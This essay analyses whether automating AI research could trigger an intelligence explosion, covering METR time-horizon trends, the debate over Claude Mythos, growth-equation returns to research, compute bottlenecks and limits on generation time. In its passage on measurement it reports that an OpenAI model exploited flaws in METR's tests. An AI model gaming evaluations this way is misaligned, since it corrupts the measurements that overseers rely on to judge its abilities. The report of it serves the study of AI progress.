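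The usual reply is that people can benefit from a machine's strengths before it replaces them. For example, drivers had computer navigation long before cars could drive themselves. But AI Impacts admits that this isn't true of every strength. If a computer reacts instantly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its speed.

AI research could have the same problem. Suppose AI works a thousand times as fast as people, but people still have to do 1% of the research at their usual pace. By Amdahl's law, research then goes about 91 times as fast as with people alone. If AI takes over the last 1%, research goes 1,000 times as fast, which is an elevenfold jump. The change is less abrupt if people's share shrinks in stages. Research goes about 500 times as fast when their share is 0.1%, and about 909 times as fast when it is 0.01%.

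Even in the abrupt case, the jump is in the speed of research. AI's abilities would start to rise much faster from their level at the time, without suddenly jumping to a higher one.

### AI's record so far

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this measures how hard a task is rather than how long the AI works, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

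*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

The doublings have also become faster. In January 2026, METR published estimates from a revised set of tasks alongside the original ones.

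| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure since 2019 reuses the original estimates for the oldest models. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The revised set lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. But the original tasks show the same speed-up, so the revision can't explain all of it.

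The speed-up may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Companies had been using little computing power for this, so they could increase the amount very quickly for a while. The analysis predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total computing power.

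A temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect, even if no single model jumped ahead of the trend. If the time horizon doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven for two years, it would end up about ten times as long as it would have been, or two years ahead of the old trend.

### The argument over Claude Mythos

The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, only two months after Opus 4.6, started an argument about whether AI had made a real jump. Anthropic combines many test results into a single score, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on that score. By AI Impacts' method, that is a four-month discontinuity.

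Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's index. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited a chart by the writer Ramez Naam to make this point, and added that success half the time is a low bar. But the two results are less independent than they look, because, as a reader of Todd's article pointed out, Naam had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. Both sides could therefore be right, since Mythos could be well ahead of the trend for Anthropic's models and close to the trend for the industry, especially as Anthropic had been behind on the index before.

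Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals. Second, Anthropic might have used unusually large amounts of computing power, which would fit a price about five times as high. Third, the model might have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length. Fourth, AI might already have been making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the fluke and the extra computing power were the most plausible, and either would produce a one-time jump. The other two would speed up progress from then on.

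METR's tests could not settle the question. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd had estimated Mythos's time horizon at around 40 hours, but the longest task in the test set took 30 hours.

Later models are better evidence of whether Mythos was a single step or the rate of progress increased. A year after Mythos, Anthropic's models should still be about four months ahead of the old trend if it was a single step, but about 16 months ahead if the rate doubled. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, but that this explanation fits less well once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October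 2025 also suggests that the rate increased.

The evidence so far therefore favours a change of slope, with at most a small jump at Mythos. Slope changes and jumps often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, in 1987 a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity (carrying electricity without resistance) by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace warned that she had observed this pattern quickly and that it needed checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

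### What would count as a discontinuity in AI

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold suits bridges but is too high for AI. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 400,000. A model would have to jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person 200 working years to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A one-year threshold would be more useful. To meet it, a model would need about 3.6 times the expected time horizon on METR's long-run trend, or about 17 times on the trend since 2024.

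Even a large jump could be hard to recognise. METR's error bars for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its true time horizon could have been more than five times the central estimate, a gap equal to about seven months of progress at the recent rate. Cheating also makes time horizons harder to estimate. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same setup, and that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

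In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new round of METR's tests that added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff found none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. A jump on checkable tasks alone might therefore change much less than it seemed to.

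A convincing case of AI jumping ahead of trend would be a model at least a year ahead of a trend that forecasters had written down beforehand. It would need to be ahead on several independent measures, with tasks hard enough that it still failed some, and the jump should also appear in ordinary work. Researchers would also need to know about the company's unreleased models, because a company that kept three generations private and then released the fourth would seem to have made a jump even if its progress had been gradual.

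Byrnes's prediction would need a different test, because the first sign might be a system no better than the leading models. If a small team matched those models with a new learning method and a handful of chips, the discontinuity would be in how much ability a given amount of computing power produces. The leading companies already have enough computing power to take that method much further.

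## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

AI progress can keep speeding up only if researchers keep finding improvements fast enough. Better AI gives a company more research labour, but by then the easiest ideas are already in use. The innovation equation that Chan and colleagues use combines these two effects, and many recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on its two exponents.

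### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. With L for research labour in place of E, and a constant written out, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, a company needs half as much computing power for the same ability. The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of a single researcher. It affects the initial speed of progress but not whether progress later speeds up or slows down.

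The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling the staff makes progress 1.87 times as fast if λ is 0.9, but only 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

The last exponent, β, measures how quickly good ideas run out, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls "fishing out" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If the number of researchers stays the same and β is zero, A doubles at regular intervals forever. With the same constant number of researchers, each doubling takes 1.52 times as long as the one before when β is 0.6, and 2.3 times as long when β is 1.2.

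Once AI does all the research, labour grows in step with efficiency, so L = C × A, where C is the company's fixed amount of computing power. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the extra AI researchers multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, and the shortage of easy ideas divides it by 2^β. So the growth rate rises only when the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1.

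Ord uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they generally differ. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's *r* is 1.3.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the threshold without exponents. Suppose each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the work needed for each doubling more than doubles.

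The equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name for the possible result. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably choose the best mix of adding researchers and improving them.

### Two cases

In both cases, λ is 0.9 and the first doubling takes six months. With a β of 0.6, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. With a β of 1.2, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long.

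| Doublings | Total gain in efficiency | Time with β = 0.6 | Time with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 times | 11 months | 13 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 21 months | 4 years |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 28 months | 15 years |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 31.5 months | 136 years |

With a β of 0.6, infinitely many doublings take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 32 months, so the model reaches infinity at that point. With a β of 1.2, it never reaches infinity.

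The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After the first two doublings, they differ by only two and a half months, which is well within the error of any current measure of AI efficiency. A company that automated all its research might still not know a year later which case it was in.

Progress can also be very fast for a while when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a company whose newly automated research doubles software efficiency in the first month. If *r* is 0.7, each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Concerns about fast progress would still apply during that year, even though no explosion follows.

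### Why month 32 is not a forecast

With a β of 0.6, the twentieth doubling takes three and a half days and the fortieth takes about 80 minutes. No company could train and test a new AI system in 80 minutes, so the model must become inaccurate well before the fortieth doubling. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, no matter how many people work on them, and that hardware speed is limited.

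Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. Physicists often treat an infinity in their equations as a sign that something they left out must start to matter before that point, and he suggests treating this one the same way. The curve could still fit very well for a time. For example, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. A curve like that also reaches infinity on a particular date, but the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since.

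The infinity also depends on the choice of equation. Economists use a power of A because it is convenient, and any power above 1 produces an infinity. Ord gives an alternative, dA/dt = A × log A, in which A squares itself over each equal stretch of time. It might go from 2 to 4, then to 16, 256 and 65,536. This is faster than exponential growth and it never stops speeding up, but A stays finite at every date. Nobody knows which kind of equation fits AI research better. (Ord also shows that the infinity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.)

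In the first case, ten doublings might take a little over two years if λ and β stay the same for that long, though they probably won't. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the returns to research fall as software approaches its limits.

### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research, because the same exponents should apply to human effort. To do so, they divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

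Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made such estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured effort by counting published papers, and efficiency by how fast the computing power needed for a given result had fallen. Their central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so an *r* below 1 is quite possible there.

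Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and calculated that after full automation each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about 17 months.

However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is the opposite of crowding. If λ is instead 0.9 and *r* is the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 25 months. *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ and β separately.

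Eth and Davidson drew on earlier Epoch estimates for a wider range of software.

| Type of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

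The last figure is their own very rough estimate. It compares a median efficiency gain of 28% a year across many types of algorithm with growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. They gave image recognition the most weight because it is closest to today's leading AI systems.

Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4, because these figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and most improvements that let AI do new things. But researchers use computing power to run experiments, and it had grown quickly throughout the period. To allow for fixed hardware, they lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

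Ho and Whitfill made the same correction more formally. They treated research effort as a mix of staff and computing power, and estimated from OpenAI's spending that computing power accounts for about two-thirds. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language models became about three times as efficient each year over the same period. These rates put *r* at about 0.95.

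Even this would be too high if AI multiplied the labour and left the computing power unchanged. In the simplest version of the mix, only the labour third would grow, so *r* would have to be divided by three. That would reduce their range of 1.2 to 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The size of the correction depends on how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which nobody has measured well.

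An *r* below 1 for software alone wouldn't rule out an explosion if AI also sped up chip design. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several technologies at once and find that advances in one can make research in another more productive. This can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas within each.

### How strong the loop is today

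All of these values of *r* apply to the case where AI does all the research. They don't measure today's loop, because people still do part of the work. If better AI speeds up only some of the research, the loop can be weak even when *r* is well above 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies *r* by two numbers: how much total research effort rises when AI's abilities improve, and how much those abilities improve when software becomes more efficient. If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even without any growth in staff or computing power. Under full automation in the simple equation, the other two numbers multiply to 1, so the product equals *r*.

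A group of economists calculates that each extra point on Epoch's index of AI ability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents launched. That would be about 60% of what the loop needs, and they think the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up research, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

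Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, was much more sceptical that September. Using the same economists' model, he found that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it at 10–20% of the necessary strength, compared with their 60%. Since the model is the same, most of the difference presumably comes from the inputs. Such a wide gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

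Naam acknowledges that the data is weak and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but not to run away by itself, because improvement will keep needing more resources from outside the loop. This seems a fair reading of the loop today. But the loop will strengthen as AI takes over more of the research, even if ideas stay just as hard to find, and a 2026 measurement can't establish how strong it will be once people are no longer needed.

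Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more relevant to full automation because it concerns λ. Naam argues that running many agents in parallel gets through a list of problems faster but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In the experiments he collected, the gains on harder problems shrank very quickly and may have stopped.

If that holds for AI research, λ could be far below 0.9. A million times as many researchers make progress about 250,000 times as fast with a λ of 0.9, but only about 250 times as fast with a λ of 0.4. If β is 0.6, a λ of 0.4 puts *r* at 0.67, so progress fades.

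But Naam's evidence may not fully apply to AI research. Much of that research consists of trying many separate ideas, and he agrees that parallel agents speed up this kind of work. People also widely credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which was a hard one.

### Rising costs

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas came to a similar conclusion by looking at spending, as Noah Smith describes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

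That conclusion is probably right, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ. In the case above that reached infinity, β was 0.6. Human researchers in that case would need about 59% more staff each time efficiency doubled to keep up the same pace. An economist studying those years would correctly report that progress was getting harder, but it would still explode once AI took over the research.

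The important question is how steeply research costs rise. With an *r* of 0.75, each doubling of efficiency would need about two and a half times as many researchers as the last. Rising costs count against an explosion only if the research bill more than doubles each time efficiency doubles, assuming that pay stays the same and the bill covers only researchers. In practice, much of the bill is for chips, so it is hard to tell from a company's accounts whether costs are rising that fast.

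### Why the estimates disagree

The largest differences come from what people count as progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how much more efficient AI software becomes each year. Some cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, while others cover all the software. Dividing each estimate by the same growth in effort, the 3.2-fold a year estimated for OpenAI, shows how much the choice matters.

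| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training, small models | 0.35 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 0.95 |
| 3.5 times | All software | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All software | 2.0 |

These figures are rough because OpenAI's effort isn't the whole industry's. Still, two estimates that are both presented as covering all the software give an *r* of 1.1 and 2.0. None of the estimates measures quite the right thing, because they concern the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run one. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research is equally effective at reducing both.

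Effort is also hard to measure. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, residual connections, which link the layers of a neural network, owed a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's staff and computers leaves out the academic research that OpenAI uses. Universities have probably grown more slowly than AI companies, so including them would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise *r*. If total effort had doubled each year instead of growing 3.2-fold, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an *r* of about 1.6.

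Past returns to research may also be a poor guide to future returns at an AI company with a fixed stock of chips. Some ideas help only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at high computing power than at low. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in computing power may have made a new set of ideas easy to find, which would stop happening if the hardware stopped growing. The historical estimates would then be too high. But they could also be too low, because they count a better AI researcher only as several ordinary ones.

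Returns probably also differ between parts of AI development. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham suggests that AI agents will be good at improving things like prompts, because they can try thousands of changes cheaply and see immediately which ones work. Pre-training is harder for them because testing whether a change helps at full scale is slow and expensive.

A self-improvement loop may soon stall if AI improves only the easy parts of the work. Suppose a training process has two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so efficiency hasn't quite doubled, and further work on the cheaper step can save at most another $0.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up for a time in this way, then slow until AI gets better at the remaining step. An estimate of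 *r* made during the fast period would be much too optimistic.

### An experiment that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing records. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to use ten years of data on four AI companies to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the results inconclusive.

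Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. This would probably narrow the range of estimates more than any other experiment, because correcting for computing power moves all their central estimates from above 1 to below it. It would also separate two things that have always grown together in the historical data.

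AI agents make a version of this practical. A company could give some groups eight times as many agents as others, with the same computing power for experiments. If labour is all that matters and λ is 0.9, the larger groups should make progress about 6.5 times as fast. If labour is only a third of the mix, they should be less than twice as fast. That difference should show up even in a fairly noisy experiment. To estimate β as well, the company could start each new round from the best algorithm of the last one and record how much more work the next doubling takes.

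The main difficulty is that an improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and only a few companies can afford to check. Ho and Whitfill therefore also want tests of how well improvements carry over from small training runs to large ones. A reader of their post doubted that such experiments would reveal much that ordinary AI research hasn't. The reader preferred to study what still stops AI from doing the research itself, such as its need for so many examples. Studying those obstacles would help to predict when AI will take over the research, but not whether progress would then speed up.

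Companies could help without running any experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these. The figures would show how fast effort is really growing, and therefore which estimates of *r* are still plausible. Companies would also need to repeat the measurements regularly, since *r* can change.

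## Computing power, time and human work as limits on the loop

Even if returns to research effort are above 1, AI progress will accelerate only while the growing number of AI researchers have enough chips to test their ideas on, time to train each new system, data to train it with, and people to do whatever AI can't. The simple growth equation leaves out most of these limits.

### Thinking and experiments

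Suppose an AI company has enough chips for ten experiments a week and then doubles its research staff. If the new researchers choose experiments so carefully that five teach the company as much as ten did before, their thinking has replaced some of the computing power. But if the company already had more good ideas than it could test, the new staff will only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Economists would call thinking and computing power substitutes in the first case and complements in the second.

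The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table gives total research effort for a company that adds AI researchers without buying more chips, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| Number of researchers | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
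|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | just under 2 |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 1,000 | just under 2 |

In the last column, research effort cannot double, however many researchers are added. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, better software alone can cause an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI. When σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, so returns to research effort only have to be above 1.

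To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at what AI companies bought as prices changed. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If it is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee. In symbols,

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where K is the computing power used for research, H is the number of staff, w is their pay and p is the price of computing power. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That gives 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

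The estimate was a σ of 2.58, which means that if pay doubles relative to the price of computing power, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then tried counting experiments instead of raw computing power. Small tests can be misleading, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's largest training run. The number they can afford is

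E = x × (research computing power ÷ computing power for the largest models)

where x measures how well results carry over from smaller experiments. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, which would pay for a third of one full-size experiment. If results carry over from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and OpenAI could run about 333 useful experiments. Increasing both budgets tenfold would leave that number the same. Better algorithms don't raise it either, because they stretch both budgets equally.

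With experiments counted this way, σ was estimated at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because, relative to pay, a unit of computing power has become cheaper while a near-full-size experiment has become more expensive.

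Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power, so they used the one report about OpenAI to assume that it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their staff figures also include people who don't do research.

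The disagreement is ultimately about whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and more research could improve those predictions. If AI researchers became steadily better at making them, x would rise with each generation and the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments.

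### Research that cannot be divided

Some research takes time however many researchers and chips a company has. If an experiment has ten steps that each take a day, and each step depends on the result of the last, the experiment takes ten days. Extra chips let a company run more such experiments side by side but don't shorten any of them.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks the usual growth models wrongly assume that enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes, even if each extra one adds less than the last. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

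Better tools allow more people or AI systems to work on a problem at once. For example, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time. In AI research, Anthropic has developed ways for teams of agents to work on one project together. Trammell describes three possible outcomes after AI takes over research:

- If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual models still work.
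- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

Trammell expects AI systems that do research to be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, because copies can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of education. That could bring a large one-time gain. But Trammell, like Salvaggio, worries that copies of one model think alike, and suspects that Einstein and Bohr together advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

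Nobody has good data on how quickly coordination tools improve. Existing estimates of returns to research effort don't help much, because they are based on human workforces that grew two- or threefold a year at most. A workforce that suddenly grows a thousandfold could run into limits that never affected a human one.

### How long each generation takes

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described what might happen once AI researchers took over the job of making computers faster. In Ord's version of the example, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

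2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year the computers are infinitely fast. (Yudkowsky's calculation with 18-month doublings works the same way.)

The generation time halves with each turn of the loop in this example. Suppose instead that it can't fall below three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip. The first four doublings happen on schedule, but each round after that takes three months.

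| Years from the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum, speed doubles each round | Three-month minimum, gains keep growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 64 |
| 4.5 | | 128 | 8,192 |
| 5 | | 512 | 17 million |

If each round takes at least some minimum time, the speed is finite on every date. When each round doubles the speed, growth settles into an ordinary exponential, although a very fast one. In the last column, the rounds multiply the speed by 4, then 8, then 16 and so on, so it grows faster than any exponential but stays finite.

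Ord proves a general version of this, which he calls the Singularity Theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive rounds take, and let ΔAₙ be the amount that round n adds to AI's ability, A. Then

A becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

The rounds have to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time, and their gains have to add up without limit. Both conditions are necessary because finitely many rounds can add only a finite amount, and even infinitely many rounds add only a finite amount if the gains shrink too fast.

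For an AI's ability to become infinite in a finite time, the lengths of its rounds of self-improvement must add up to a finite total, and the gains must not. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Ten rounds take nearly three years, a thousand take seven and a half, and a million take over fourteen, and the total grows without limit. Ability therefore never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. If the times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01 for the nth round, their total is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1/n are enough to make ability infinite within that time.

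Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops in AI development take very different amounts of time. An AI system can improve its scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work) in seconds. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones also advance.

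He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI takes over from people and generation times fall, continue at a steady, very fast rate once those times can't fall any further, and then slow as AI approaches some ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the length of the development cycle limits progress once research is fast enough.

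A minimum generation time is little comfort to anyone worried about losing control. Ord notes that if AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Training runs

The longest part of a generation is usually the training run. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can now take three months or more. New models may come out more often than that, because a company can start training one before it finishes another. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only two months after Opus 4.6, for example, but that doesn't mean Opus 4.6 helped build Mythos from start to finish.

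Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimated that companies would have no reason to train for longer than about nine months, because a company that waits can use better chips and algorithms. It expected training runs to reach that limit around 2027. *The longest training run*, an earlier Epoch analysis by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), had put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

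The best length for a training run depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve. In Epoch's updated figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so a month of training achieves about four times as much if it happens a year later. The best length is then 12 months divided by the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 8.6 months. If AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the same formula would give about one month. Companies would choose much shorter runs during an intelligence explosion, because a long run would be out of date before it finished.

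With a fixed number of chips, however, a shorter run uses less computing power, so a company has to choose how much of each efficiency gain to use for shortening runs. If training became four times as efficient, the company could train a model of the same ability in about three weeks instead of three months. It could also keep training for three months and get a more capable model, or split the gain by training for six weeks with twice the original effective compute.

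Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again. In Forethought's 2025 report, Eth and Davidson name retraining time and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles to a software-only explosion, and conclude that there are plausible ways around both. In a small early example mentioned by Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, which would save about a day on a three-month run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training will hold back progress.

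### Tasks only people can do

By Amdahl's law, if people still do a tenth of the research at their usual speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast. But people whose other tasks AI has taken over can help with the remaining tasks, and a company may be able to get by with less of the work that is in short supply.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds both possibilities into a model of AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and L is the number of human researchers, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise total research effort above

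L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one research task makes up for less work on another. If σ is zero, extra work on one task can't replace work on another, and the formula gives the same ceiling on speedup as Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, which allows a far larger speedup.

| Tasks only people can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
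| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

AI progress can keep accelerating even if people always have some tasks left, but only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough and AI also comes to need less computing power to run. As AI learns to do more tasks, a company has to spread the same chips over more work, so it needs these efficiency gains to run more automated researchers. Without them, the number of automated researchers stays the same while ideas get harder to find. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough either, because the tasks left to people would then limit progress.

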